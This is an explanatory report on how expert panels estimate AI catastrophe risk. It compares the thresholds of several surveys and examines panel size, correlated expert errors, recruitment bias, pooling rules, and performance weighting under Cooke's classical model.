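The difference in harm thresholds probably explains more of the gap between the estimates than anything else. Ten per cent of the world's population is about 800 million people, 800 times the number of deaths that MIT's scale required. Saeri and colleagues point to this difference when they compare their results with those of earlier tournaments, whose estimates for 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. Because the questions differed so much, answers that differ by a factor of 70 do not necessarily contradict each other.

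But the threshold can't explain everything. LEAP's experts gave a 62% chance of the smaller harm event by 2050 and, if it happens at all, a one-in-four chance that it comes by 2031. Multiplying these gives about a 15% chance by 2031. Any event that kills a million people or costs $100 billion would also qualify as LEAP's smaller event, so LEAP's figure should be higher than MIT's, but it is lower than MIT's 21.5%. The comparison is rough, because the product of two medians need not be the median expert's view, and MIT's experts could also count political harm and gradual losses. Even so, it suggests that MIT's figure is higher partly because its panel was more pessimistic.

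One likely reason is recruitment. MIT's experts were specialists in AI risk, some had put themselves forward, and each rated the dangers closest to their own work. Saeri and colleagues say all of this could raise the figures. They also say their results agree with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", which is weak support because 2.2% and 21.5% would also meet that standard.

The choice of average also matters. MIT published means and the institute published medians. If six experts out of ten say 5% and the other four say 45%, the mean is 21% and the median is 5%. The five-level format may also have had an effect, since someone who had no idea and spread the 100 points evenly would put 20% on catastrophe.

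Time horizons are easier to adjust for. If the annual risk stays constant, 0.3% a year comes to about 1.5% over five years, and 1.5% a year comes to about 7%. Comparing the biological figures with MIT's without this adjustment makes the panels seem further apart than they are.

MIT's experts estimated the risk for a world with no new safeguards and for one with sensible new safeguards, but nobody asked them how likely either world was, so neither 21.5% nor 12% is a forecast of what will happen. LEAP's 0.3% is a forecast, because its experts could allow for whatever safeguards they expected.

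### What has changed since the panels answered

AI has advanced since these panels gave their answers. The tournament ended shortly before the release of ChatGPT, and one of the biological risk study's main conditions was out of date by the time the study appeared. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with actual progress over the 18 months to October 2026. As in the tournament, superforecasters had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts less. Leaders of AI companies were the only group that had mostly been too optimistic, though only slightly.

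The MIT panel finished in November 2025. Since then, Anthropic has withheld its Mythos model from general release, which some LEAP forecasters took as evidence that dangerous capabilities had arrived. In July 2026, an AI model matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting benchmark. If the MIT experts expected slower progress than this, as most forecasters did, their figures for dangerous capabilities and cyberattacks may now be too low by their own reasoning. But they never stated what progress they expected, so readers can't correct the figures. LEAP's forecasts should stay useful for longer because they are separated by scenario, and readers can give more weight to the rapid scenario as events start to resemble it.

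Asking the same people again is better still. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists question wording, respondent selection and anchoring among the weaknesses of expert surveys, but notes that a fixed panel at least lets researchers follow how each person's views change. LEAP first collected such updates in its eighth wave, when panellists returned to a question they had answered in the summer of 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

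## How does the number of experts affect the result?

A larger panel can improve a published figure in three ways. It can make the figure more stable, so that a second panel recruited in the same way would give nearly the same answer. It can bring the figure closer to the truth. It can also make the panel more likely to include someone with a view that few experts share. Ten people may be plenty for accuracy but far too few for stability, so whether a panel is large enough depends on what its organisers want to publish.

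### Stability

Suppose that 20% of all the experts in a field would call some risk catastrophic, and that organisers pick *n* of these experts at random. The share of the panel that answers "catastrophic" will usually miss 20% by a few points, simply through the luck of the draw. The standard error gives the typical size of the miss, with *p* as the true share:

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

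The standard error of a proportion *p* estimated from *n* experts is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With *p* at 0.2, the standard error is 12.6 percentage points for a panel of ten, 6.9 for a panel of 34 and 3.1 for a panel of 163. In the MIT Delphi study, the number of experts rating each risk ranged from 34, for environmental harm, to 163, for lack of transparency in AI systems. Because *n* is under a square root, organisers need four times as many experts to halve the standard error.

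By chance, about one in nine panels of ten experts would have no member who chose "catastrophic", and about one in eight would have four or more. Two careful teams could therefore report 0% and 40% for the same risk, even with the same method and no change in expert opinion.

The formula assumes that each expert picks one category. MIT's experts instead spread points over the categories, which makes the average steadier because experts who can put 20 points on catastrophe differ less from one another than experts who must answer yes or no. For weapons and cyberattacks, with 84 raters and an average of 21%, the formula gives a standard error of 4.4 points, while the interval that Saeri and colleagues published implies about 3.2. The same reduction would leave a standard error of nearly 4 points on the 12% for environmental harm with mitigations, so that risk may not belong among the five above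 10%.

A stable average is also easy to mistake for an accurate one. In *Comparing electricity generation technologies based on multiple criteria scores* (2021), 20 experts scored ways of generating power, and most of the average scores for coal settled after about five people had answered. The paper concludes that more scores from the same pool would have changed little, but acknowledges that a different group of experts might have given quite different ones. *Soft Triangles for Expert Aggregation* (2019) retells an old joke in which 1,000 people estimate the size of the emperor's nose, producing an average with a tiny standard error even if none of them knows anything about the emperor.

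### Rare views

If one expert in ten holds a certain view, a randomly chosen panel of ten has a 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, chance of including nobody who holds it. The panel must have at least 29 experts for that chance to fall below 5%. If one expert in fifty holds the view, the panel must have at least 149, and a panel of 34 is about as likely to miss the view as to include it.

This matters for AI harms because the relevant knowledge is often rare. Perhaps only a few people have tried to get a language model to help with a particular step of an attack and know where the model fails. Their view may be wrong, as the outlying starfish estimate was, but the other panellists can examine an argument only if somebody makes it.

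Some evidence suggests that small panels cover the arguments well. *The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025) reports that every category of reasoning had appeared by the time the fifth expert answered, and that six-person panels on endurance and strength training also stopped producing new themes before the sixth expert answered. But a randomly chosen panel of five would miss a view held by one in ten experts 59% of the time. Both can be true, because it takes fewer experts to cover the broad categories of reasoning than to cover the specific views. New themes would also stop appearing early if the organisers recruited people who think alike.

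Organisers who know that a minority position exists can invite someone who holds it instead of relying on random draws. A panel of eight chosen this way may represent a wider range of views than 30 people from one conference. The minority view may still barely affect the result, because a median hardly moves when one expert in ten gives an extreme answer. Readers will learn the minority's reasoning only if the organisers publish the experts' written reasons.

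### Why accuracy stops improving

Averaging experts' estimates helps because some guess too high and others too low, so their mistakes partly cancel out. The mean is then closer to the truth than most of the individual estimates. This works well only if the mistakes are unrelated.

An expert's error is the difference between the expert's answer and the true value. Assume that each expert's errors average zero over many questions and have variance σ² (the average squared error), and that any two experts' errors have the same correlation ρ. A ρ of 0 means that the experts' errors are unrelated, and a ρ of 1 means that every expert makes the same error on each question.

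The variance of the sum of *n* errors consists of *n* variances, each σ², and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances, each ρσ². Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the mean:

[*n*σ² + *n*(*n* − 1)ρσ²] / *n*² = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*]

As the panel grows, (1 − ρ)/*n* shrinks towards zero but ρ stays the same, so adding experts does not reduce the error they share.

A panel of *m* independent experts would have a variance of σ²/*m*. Setting this equal to the expression above and solving for *m* gives the effective number of experts:

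*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

This cannot exceed 1/ρ. In the table, a single expert is typically off by 10 percentage points and ρ is 0.3.

| Panel size | Typical error if independent | Typical error at ρ = 0.3 | Effective number of experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 points | 10.0 points | 1 |
| 5 | 4.5 points | 6.6 points | 2.3 |
| 20 | 2.2 points | 5.8 points | 3.0 |
| 272 | 0.6 points | 5.5 points | 3.3 |

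Going from 20 experts to 272 reduces the error by about a third of a point. Worse, the panel's answers wouldn't show how large the remaining error is. A shared mistake doesn't make the experts' answers differ, so the spread of the answers reflects only the errors particular to each expert. A standard error calculated from the spread of the 272 answers would be about 0.5 points, while the typical error is 5.5.

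The effective-number formula comes from Clemen and Winkler's *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985). They warned that the value of each additional source can fall very rapidly when sources depend on one another. *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, by Broomell and Budescu, shows that Robin Hogarth had reached an equivalent result in 1978 by asking how closely a group's average follows the truth. Hogarth's version makes clear that correlation between experts matters as much as their individual skill.

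A tenth specialist from the same research community as the first nine may improve a panel's average less than a moderately informed outsider would, because the specialist may make similar mistakes to the others. For example, suppose two experts are each typically off by 10 points, and their errors have a correlation of 0.8. Their average is typically off by 9.5 points. If the organisers replace one of them with a weaker expert, who is typically off by 14 points but makes unrelated mistakes, the average is typically off by 8.6 points.

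### How strongly experts' errors are correlated

Broomell and Budescu collected correlations measured in several fields. Thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast its page sales from the same five pieces of information, and their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. The correlations were 0.76 to 0.79 in studies in medicine, and 0.82 to 0.97 in studies of economic models and sports forecasts.

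These numbers probably overstate the problem, because they compare the experts' answers rather than their errors. Volcanologists estimating an eruption's volume will all give large numbers because eruptions are large, so their agreement doesn't show a shared mistake. *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) therefore looks at where the true value fell within each expert's stated distribution. Across 40 panels, the average correlation between experts on this measure was 0.39. If the errors in their best guesses are about as strongly correlated, a panel of any size is worth at most 2.6 independent experts.

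Experts make similar mistakes because they have similar training, use similar methods, read the same data and hear each other's opinions. In Broomell and Budescu's mathematical model, the most important factor is how strongly the pieces of evidence correlate. When they all support the same conclusion, even experts who weigh them differently reach it. AI risk seems to have this problem, since specialists follow the same benchmark scores and the same few incidents. But nobody can measure ρ, the correlation between experts' errors, for the probability of an AI catastrophe, because measuring errors requires knowing the correct answer. The 0.3 in the table is an illustration, and the true value could easily be higher.

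### Two groups with the same question

A workshop run by the research organisation SaferAI shows how far apart two groups can end up. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked cybersecurity experts how likely a criminal group would be to succeed in creating malware with a language model's help. The experts assumed a 25% chance of success without this help. They then estimated the chance with it for each of five hacking exercises from a benchmark called Cybench, assuming each time that the exercise was the hardest the model could solve.

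The organisers split the experts into two groups, because larger groups tend not to make full use of everyone's opinion, and put colleagues from the same organisation in different groups. Both groups got the same material. For each exercise, the experts had seven and a half minutes to read and answer individually, five to discuss and two and a half to revise. These are the averages of their final answers:

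| Hardest exercise the model can solve (fastest human team's time) | Group A | Group B | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun (7 minutes) | 28.3% | 27.0% | 1.3 |
| Network Tools (42 minutes) | 41.5% | 27.7% | 13.8 |
| Unbreakable (2 hours 3 minutes) | 39.0% | 30.0% | 9.0 |
| Just Another Pickle Jail (4 hours 4 minutes) | 58.3% | 33.0% | 25.3 |
| Frog WAF (5 hours 30 minutes) | 71.7% | 38.0% | 33.7 |

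*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) reports an average gap of 16.6 percentage points. Group A had only four members and group B only three. For the three hardest exercises, the published table has only three answers from A and two from B, after the organisers excluded responses from two people who had misread the question.

The experts within each group agreed closely. For the hardest exercise, the experts in group A answered 70%, 70% and 75%, and both experts in group B answered 38%. Someone who saw only group A's answers would have thought the panel agreed on about 72%, give or take a few points. The average of all five answers is 58%, which is 12 points from the nearest answer. If group A had had two experts and group B three, the average would have been about 51%.

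Each group had settled on its own argument. Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skills, so a model that solves hard exercises would help them a lot. Group B reasoned that the exercises are isolated puzzles, while real malware development involves many connected problems, and that few criminals know how to use a model well. Both arguments are reasonable, and a larger panel would not have shown which is right. Murray and colleagues suggest studies that directly measure how much a model helps people do the task.

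They attribute the gap to the discussions, and the experts' notes give some support for this. One member of group B wrote that the discussion had shifted their attention from how hard the exercise was to whether it resembled a real network. However, the groups' individual first answers to the second exercise were already nearly 16 points apart, when they had discussed only one exercise, so some of the gap may come from who happened to be in which group. Some may also come from the wording, since participants asked how well defended the target was and how long the criminals had, and various experts answered with slightly different assumptions.

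If all the experts had met in one group, they might have settled on one of the two arguments, and nobody would have seen the gap. Organisers with 20 experts can probably learn more from four separate groups of five than from one discussion among all 20. Averaging across the groups also removes some of the error that arises when members of a group persuade each other.

### Larger panels in practice

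Cooke's 40 panels, with 698 experts in all, answered questions with known answers, so their accuracy can be compared with their size. For each question, Cooke averaged the experts' median estimates. The percentage error of these averages did not fall as panels grew, and if anything it rose slightly. On average, they were barely more accurate than one expert picked at random.

The derivation above doesn't predict this because it assumes that errors have a stable variance. Cooke's experts were estimating things like volumes and amounts of money, where a person can be wrong by a factor of a thousand or more. Such errors are "fat-tailed", meaning that enormous ones keep occurring. Each one pulls the mean toward it, and a bigger panel is more likely to include one.

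Larger panels had somewhat better-calibrated members on average, but the relationship was weak. Nobody assigned panel sizes at random, so the larger panels may have had harder questions. The formula for combining the experts' answers mattered far more than panel size. In a related set of 49 panels, averaging the experts' medians gave a mean error of 1,472 times the true value, while combining their full distributions with equal weights and taking the median gave a mean error of 3.8 times.

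*Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods* came closer to the textbook result, finding that adding experts made the averaged estimates more accurate, with diminishing returns, and made very bad results less likely. Its experts were estimating correlations, which must fall between −1 and 1, so there was a limit to how wrong any one estimate could be. Probabilities have limits too, which makes averaging them safer, at least when they aren't so small that factors of ten matter. The number of attackers or the dollars lost per attack has no such limit. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), a later Delphi study with nine experts, found that answers about such quantities varied much more than answers about probabilities. When experts estimate these quantities, adding more of them does little to make up for a pooling rule that is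 sensitive to extreme answers.

Guidance on panel size varies. *Towards an Understanding of Developer Experience-Driven Transparency in Software Ecosystems* (2025), which used a Delphi panel of 30, notes that there is no agreed best size and that panels often have 15 to 20 members. *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters* (2025), a review of clinical trials, reports that the most common elicitation protocols recommend four to ten experts, because larger groups are hard to manage and may reduce the quality of each person's answers. It also cites an argument that the benefit of each extra expert declines beyond 12. More than half of the articles reviewed in *Aggregating predictions from experts* (2019) combined forecasts from fewer than ten people.

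These small numbers look sensible under the formula for correlated errors. If the correlation between experts' errors is ρ = 0.3, 12 experts provide as much information as 2.8 independent ones, which is 84% of what an unlimited panel could provide. But this justifies a small panel only when its purpose is to estimate a quantity. A dozen answers are too few to support a claim about a share of experts, such as that 30% of them consider a risk catastrophic.

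### Who agrees to take part

All of these formulas treat the panel as a random sample of experts in the field. In practice, organisers send invitations and most people decline. Saeri and colleagues tracked 826 invitations, sent to people in their own database and to colleagues nominated by participants. Of those invited, 163 (20%) completed the survey. (The most-rated risk also had 163 raters, by coincidence.) The other 109 panel members presumably came through a public self-nomination form and professional networks, where the team could not track how many people had the chance to join.

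SaferAI got a similar response to its invitations. For the study with nine experts, Murray and colleagues approached 43 people with an established record in cybersecurity or experience of similar studies, and they describe the nine as a convenience sample. For the earlier workshop, the organisers invited 20 experts. Eleven accepted, and seven answered every question.

A low response rate doesn't bias the result if the people who decline hold the same views as those who accept. But if 30% of the 826 invited experts were very worried about AI, and they were twice as likely to accept as the others (30% against 15%), about 74 worried experts and 87 others would join. The response rate would be 20%, as in the MIT study, but 46% of the panel would be very worried. The usual 95% interval would run from 38% to 54%, which excludes the true figure of 30%. Inviting ten times as many experts would narrow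 the interval to between 44% and 49%, but the estimate would be no closer to 30%.

The bias could also run the other way, for instance if the most worried specialists were too busy to fill in surveys. If a fifth of the invited experts respond and 46% of those are very worried, the share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 9% to 89% without some assumption about the people who declined. That range is too pessimistic for practical use, since the people who declined probably don't all think alike, but it shows how much of the precision in a published interval depends on who didn't answer.

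The pool of experts who agree to take part is also small. At least three of the experts named as participants in SaferAI's workshop are authors of its later cyber study, and one was an author of the workshop paper. When the same people contribute to several studies, agreement between the studies is weaker evidence than it seems, for the same reason that agreement within a group is. Organisers could learn about the experts who decline by asking each of them one question, such as whether they think the risk is above or below 10%. Readers would probably learn more about bias from even a few dozen replies than from another hundred volunteers.

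## Should some experts count for more than others?

Suppose five experts put the chance of some harm at 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 50%, and the organisers want to publish one number. The mean is 13.6%, the median is 5%, and the geometric mean of the odds gives 6.1%. All three rules treat the experts alike, since swapping two experts' answers would not change the result. But a single extreme answer can move the mean a long way without moving the median at all, so by choosing a rule, the organisers also decide how much such an answer counts.

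### Three pooling rules

To calculate the geometric mean of the odds, the analyst converts each probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), so that 50% becomes 1 and 1% becomes 1/99. The five odds multiply to about 0.0000012. The fifth root of that product is 0.0655, and converting it back to a probability gives 0.0655/1.0655, or 6.1%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds gives the same answer, so forecasters often call the method "averaging log odds".

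The table shows what happens when one of the five experts gives a different answer.

| Change | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.6% | 5% | 6.1% |
| Highest answer rises from 50% to 90% | 21.6% | 5% | 9.2% |
| Lowest answer falls from 1% to one in a million | 13.4% | 5% | 1.0% |
| Middle answer rises from 5% to 9% | 14.4% | 9% | 6.9% |

When most answers are low, one high answer can dominate the mean. The expert who says 50% contributes 10 of the 13.6 points, and without that person the mean would be 4.5%. No expert can lower the mean nearly as much, because no answer can go below zero. The geometric mean of the odds is vulnerable to very low answers, and one expert who answers exactly 0% makes the pooled figure zero whatever the others think. The median is not distorted by an extreme answer at either end, although the middle expert can move it anywhere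 between 2% and 10%.

*Average probabilities, not log odds* describes a situation in which the mean is exactly right: one expert has taken all the available evidence into account, the others have nothing to add, and nobody can tell which expert that is. With five experts, each has a one-in-five chance of being that person, and the mean follows from the ordinary rules of probability. The essay also points out that averaged log odds can be incoherent. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the other two. Averaging log odds gives each event 32.5%, which adds up to less than 100%. The analyst can rescale the figures, but then the probability of the first event depends on whether anyone asked about the other two.

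Readers of the essay objected with the example of a lottery. If nine people put the chance of winning at one in 100 million and a tenth puts it at one in ten, the mean is about one in 100, which would make the ticket well worth buying. In this example, the nine who gave very low answers are the ones who know how lotteries work. One reader simulated experts who all watched the same evidence accumulate, some for longer than others. In the simulation, the better-informed experts tended to give more extreme answers, and averaging log odds beat averaging probabilities. The same reader reported that medians and averaged log odds also do better on yes-or-no questions at Metaculus, a forecasting website.

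That is decent evidence for everyday forecasting, but it doesn't settle how to combine forecasts of a possible catastrophe. The median makes sense if an extreme answer is probably a mistake, such as a misread question. Averaging log odds makes sense if an answer near zero probably reflects knowledge. The mean is better if the alarmed minority could well be right, particularly when someone will multiply the pooled probability by the size of the loss. Five answers can't show which description fits the panel, but the experts' written reasons might.

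None of the three rules accounts for separate pieces of evidence adding up. Suppose two experts both start at 50%, each finds different evidence against a claim, and each ends at 25%. Each expert's evidence multiplies the odds against the claim by 3, so together they multiply the odds by 9, and someone who knew all the evidence should say 10%. If both experts had started at 10% and risen to 25%, the combined evidence would justify 50%. All three rules give 25% in both cases. This is probably a minor problem for AI risk, where specialists mostly share the same evidence.

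When experts estimate a quantity, the analyst can pool their whole distributions instead of single numbers. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) describes a case in which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention asked 48 experts how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The answer was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, but the median of their averaged distributions was close to 200.

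Averaging the ends of experts' ranges is worse, since it can make a divided panel look nearly certain, as an earlier example showed. Colson and Cooke (2017) report in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* that in 18 of 33 studies, the averaged ranges were so badly calibrated that a standard test at the 5% level would reject them.

### Cooke's classical model

Organisers can also give experts different weights. The best-known method is the classical model, developed by Roger Cooke, a mathematician based in the Netherlands. It weights experts by their answers to seed questions, such as the one about beef.

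For every question, the expert gives three values that they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These divide the possible answers into four intervals, with implied probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. If a perfectly calibrated expert answered 20 seed questions, the true value would fall in the four intervals 1, 9, 9 and 1 times on average.

The calibration score measures how surprising the actual counts would be if the expert's probabilities were right. With *N* questions, *sᵢ* as the share of true values in interval *i* and *pᵢ* as the stated probability, Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model for Structured Expert*, gives the test statistic as

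*r* = 2*N* Σ *sᵢ* ln(*sᵢ*/*pᵢ*)

For a well-calibrated expert, *r* roughly follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The score is the probability that a variable with this distribution is at least as large as *r*.

When the counts are 1, 9, 9 and 1, every *sᵢ* equals *pᵢ*, so *r* is 0 and the score is 1. Now take an expert with counts of 4, 6, 6 and 4. The shares are 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, so

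*r* = 40 × [2 × 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.05) + 2 × 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.45)] ≈ 12.4

A chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom is that large only about 0.6% of the time, so this expert scores 0.006. Eight of the 20 true values fell outside the expert's 90% ranges, when only two should have.

| True values in each interval | Calibration score | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 9, 9, 1 | 1 | Nothing |
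| 2, 8, 8, 2 | 0.62 | Ranges slightly too narrow |
| 0, 10, 10, 0 | 0.24 | Ranges too wide |
| 3, 7, 7, 3 | 0.10 | Ranges too narrow |
| 1, 15, 3, 1 | 0.03 | Middle values usually too high |
| 4, 6, 6, 4 | 0.006 | Ranges far too narrow |

Changing the counts from 3, 7, 7, 3 to 4, 6, 6, 4 affects where only two of the 20 true values fell, but it reduces the score by a factor of 17.

Calibration alone would reward experts whose ranges are uselessly wide but have the right hit rate. The information score therefore measures how concentrated each expert's answers are, compared with an even spread over a range that covers the whole panel's answers and the true value, plus a small margin. For one question, it is the sum of *pᵢ* ln(*pᵢ*/*wᵢ*), where *wᵢ* is the share of that range in interval *i*. If the range runs from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55. One who answers 40,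 50 and 60 scores 1.15, so halving the width of the 90% range roughly doubles the score here. The analyst averages the scores over the seed questions.

An expert's weight is the calibration score multiplied by the information score, or zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off. Cooke includes the cut-off because, without one, experts could sometimes expect a higher score in the long run by misstating their beliefs. The theory doesn't determine the cut-off's level, so the analyst tries different levels and keeps the one at which the combined distribution does best on the seed questions. The analyst then scales the weights to add up to 1 and uses them to average the experts' distributions.

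Suppose a cautious expert has a calibration score of 0.62 and an information score of 0.55, while a bold one has 0.006 and 1.15. Multiplying each expert's two scores gives 0.341 for the cautious expert and 0.007 for the bold one. The cautious expert therefore gets 98% of the weight, or all of it if the calibration cut-off is above 0.006. Calibration largely determines the weights, and information matters mainly between experts who are about equally well calibrated.

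### How well performance weights work

Cooke and colleagues have data on 530 experts from 49 studies carried out since 2006. About three-quarters of them were so poorly calibrated that a statistical test rejected their probabilities at the 5% level. Weighting experts equally therefore gives most of the weight to people whose ranges are unreliable, though their errors may partly cancel out.

The differences between experts also seem to be real. For each study, the team shuffled the answers to each seed question among the panel's members 1,000 times, creating imaginary experts with a mix of different people's answers. If good scores were only luck, the real panels should have looked like the shuffled ones. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average calibration score was higher than in 95% of the shuffled panels, while luck would have produced two or three such studies. The team estimates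 that luck alone might explain the differences in about one panel in five.

It is harder to show that the resulting weights help with new questions. Colson and Cooke first compared performance weights with equal weights on the same seed questions used to set the performance weights. Performance weights scored higher in 32 of 33 studies, but this shows little, because the analysts had fitted them to those answers. Colson and Cooke then calculated weights from 80% of the seed questions, tested them on the remaining 20%, and repeated this for every possible split. Performance weights scored higher in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by chance only about once in a thousand times. However, the typical ratio of their combined score (calibration times information) to that of equal weights fell from 3.36 to 1.44.

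Performance weights did better than equal weights in 42 of 49 studies. The 49 include the 33 earlier studies, so this result updates the earlier one but doesn't independently confirm it. On the held-out questions, the average calibration score was 0.43 for performance weights and 0.54 for equal weights, so the advantage of performance weights came from narrower ranges that were still reasonably well calibrated. For most purposes, the narrower ranges are worth the loss in calibration. For a catastrophe, where the upper end of the range may matter most, some decision-makers would reasonably prefer the wider range.

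Performance weights help less with single best estimates. Cooke and colleagues used the plain average of experts' medians as their benchmark. Its errors were typically 1.46 times as large as those from averaging distributions equally, and 1.65 times as large as those from weighting the distributions by performance. Equal weights therefore produced errors only about 13% larger than performance weights did, and most of the benefit came from asking experts for distributions. Cooke reports a bigger gap when very large misses count in full, with an average error of 2.2 times the true value for performance weights, compared with the 3.8 given earlier for equal weights.

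The results also vary a lot between studies. In a study of how dangerous various doses of bioterror agents are to people, performance weights had twice the combined score of equal weights on held-out questions. In a study of the effectiveness of surgery, performance weights had less than half the score of equal weights.

### The critics

Robert Clemen, a decision analyst, concluded in a 1989 review, *Combining forecasts*, that simple combinations often work reasonably well compared with complex ones. In *Comment on Cooke's classical method* (2008), he asked whether the method encourages experts to be honest on each question, and whether it works outside the seed questions. To test the second point, he removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and used them to predict the missing answer. Performance weights beat equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, but they would do at least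 that well about 21% of the time by chance if each method were equally likely to win.

Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, replied that removing questions one at a time is unfair to performance weights, because it shifts weight towards whoever did worst on the missing question. In a later example, two experts predict the tosses of a coin, one always giving heads an 80% chance and the other 20%. After five heads and five tails, they deserve equal weight, and their combined forecast is 50%. If the analyst removes one of the tails, the first expert fits the remaining tosses four times as well as the second and gets four times the weight. The combined forecast then gives the missing tail only a 32% chance. Removing a head gives that head a 32% chance too, so the combination looks bad on all ten tosses.

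The objection is sound, though Cooke offered it only as a partial explanation of Clemen's result. His test used 13 studies with at least 16 seed questions each. He split each study's questions in half, used each half to predict the other, and found that performance weights did better in 20 of 26 comparisons. Lin and Cheng later removed questions one at a time, and found a significant advantage for performance weights in a set of 28 studies but not in a set of 40. According to Colson and Cooke, some of Lin and Cheng's figures differ greatly from those published for the same studies.

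Overall, the evidence favours performance weights, with some reservations. Cooke invented the method and is an author of both large tests. Those tests also evaluate the weights using the same combined score that determines them, which may not be what a decision-maker cares about. In Cooke's reply to Clemen, two forecasters each give 1,000 forecasts of rain, spread evenly from 5% to 95%. For the first, it rains exactly as often as forecast. For the second, it never rains after a forecast below 50% and always rains after one above 50%. The first is perfectly calibrated and the second is badly miscalibrated, yet a standard scoring rule for individual forecasts gives the second the better score, 0.835 to 0.665. Cooke uses the example to show that the two kinds of score reward different things, but most people deciding whether to carry an umbrella would want the second forecaster.

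The weights can also be unstable. A 2018 study of ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 seed questions. The analysts calculated weights from different sets of 13 questions. Eight experts got some weight at least once, and seven of them went from none of the weight to all of it depending on which three questions were left out. Cooke and colleagues accept that tests like these support the method in general, not any particular set of weights.

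Performance weighting can give a single expert all the weight. This happened to the best expert in 12 of the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke examined, under the most commonly used version of the model. One of those panels, on earthquake and volcanic hazards to nuclear waste sites in Japan, had 21 members. The other 20 still contributed, because identifying the best expert required testing all of them. But readers who see "21 experts" are unlikely to guess that the published distribution came from one person.

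### Seed questions for AI harms

Seed questions should come from the experts' own field and resemble the real questions. Finding them takes work even in established sciences. In the ice-sheet study, the team spent more time agreeing on the seed questions than writing them.

Good test questions probably exist for some parts of AI risk. Organisers who want to know how many fraud attempts will use cloned voices could ask experts how many complaints of a certain type a police agency will receive next quarter. To learn how much a model would help attackers, they could ask about trials whose results are about to come out. Risk models like those Murray and colleagues build contain many such quantities, and it would be useful to know which experts give reliable ranges for them.

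Seed questions are much harder to find for catastrophes, partly because small probabilities take a long time to check. Suppose one expert gives each of 20 unlikely and unrelated harms a 0.3% chance, and another gives each a 3% chance. If the first is right, there is a 94% chance that none of the harms occurs. If the second is right, there is still a 54% chance. So if nothing happens, as is likely either way, the evidence favours the first expert by less than two to one. Favouring the first expert by 20 to one would take about 110 such harms, none of which occurred. The harms would also have to be informative about AI catastrophes, which is the harder requirement to meet.

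The choice of seed questions could also determine which group gets more weight. In the forecasting tournament described earlier, domain experts beat superforecasters on AI progress but not overall, so using only the AI questions would favour domain experts and probably produce a higher risk estimate. With the full set, weighting by accuracy might hardly change the average, since accuracy was almost unrelated to views of long-term risk.

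The field also changes quickly. Someone who accurately predicted what last year's models could do may have understood how the field works, or may just have expected rapid progress in a year when it happened. Ten or 20 seed questions about the same year can't distinguish these explanations, because one lucky guess about the pace of progress would help with all of them.

### When groups disagree

Even organisers who weight every expert equally have to decide whom to invite, and that choice can change the average. Suppose that every domain expert puts a risk at 10% and every generalist forecaster puts it at 1%. A panel of 90 domain experts and 10 forecasters has a mean of 9.1%, while a panel of 10 domain experts and 90 forecasters has a mean of 1.9%. The first mean is almost five times the second, although each group gives the same estimate in both panels and each person counts equally.

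| Domain experts / forecasters | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 / 10 | 9.1% | 10% | 8.0% |
| 50 / 50 | 5.5% | 5.5% | 3.2% |
| 10 / 90 | 1.9% | 1% | 1.3% |

The median protects well against a single extreme expert, but it doesn't help here because it equals the larger group's answer, whatever the smaller group's answer is. A panel of 51 domain experts and 49 forecasters would have a median of 10%, and adding three forecasters would reduce it to 1%.

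Headcount is a poor basis for weighting groups because people in the same group tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors within each group have a correlation of 0.3, the formula in the previous section makes the 90 domain experts equivalent to 3.2 independent experts and the 10 forecasters equivalent to 2.7. Weighting the groups by those numbers gives 5.9%, close to the 5.5% from weighting them equally. This assumes that the two groups' errors are equally large and unrelated to each other, which nobody can check for forecasts of a catastrophe. Still, the calculation suggests that a group nine times as large should get much less than nine times the weight.

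Weighting groups equally isn't neutral either, because someone has to define the groups. If the organisers split the domain experts into academics and industry researchers, there would be three equally weighted groups with estimates of 10%, 10% and 1%, which average 7%. Each further split of the domain experts would raise the average again without adding any new opinions.

### Equal weights, performance weights or separate figures

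Equal weights are easiest to defend when there are no relevant seed questions, which for now is the case for most questions about AI catastrophe. They are simple to calculate, and organisers can't adjust them after seeing the answers. Clemen compared them to an index fund, which professional stock pickers rarely seem to beat. The comparison is a fair warning against clever weighting schemes, although in the larger tests, weighting experts by their performance on seed questions mostly beat equal weighting.

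Performance weights are worth the effort when the question concerns a measurable quantity, suitable seed questions exist and the width of the range matters to the decision. Questions about the number of attacks in a year and the cost of each are good candidates. Organisers should publish the performance-weighted result beside the equal-weighted one, along with each expert's share of the weight. The choice of method matters little if the two results are close, but if they are far apart, readers need to know whether the difference depends on one person.

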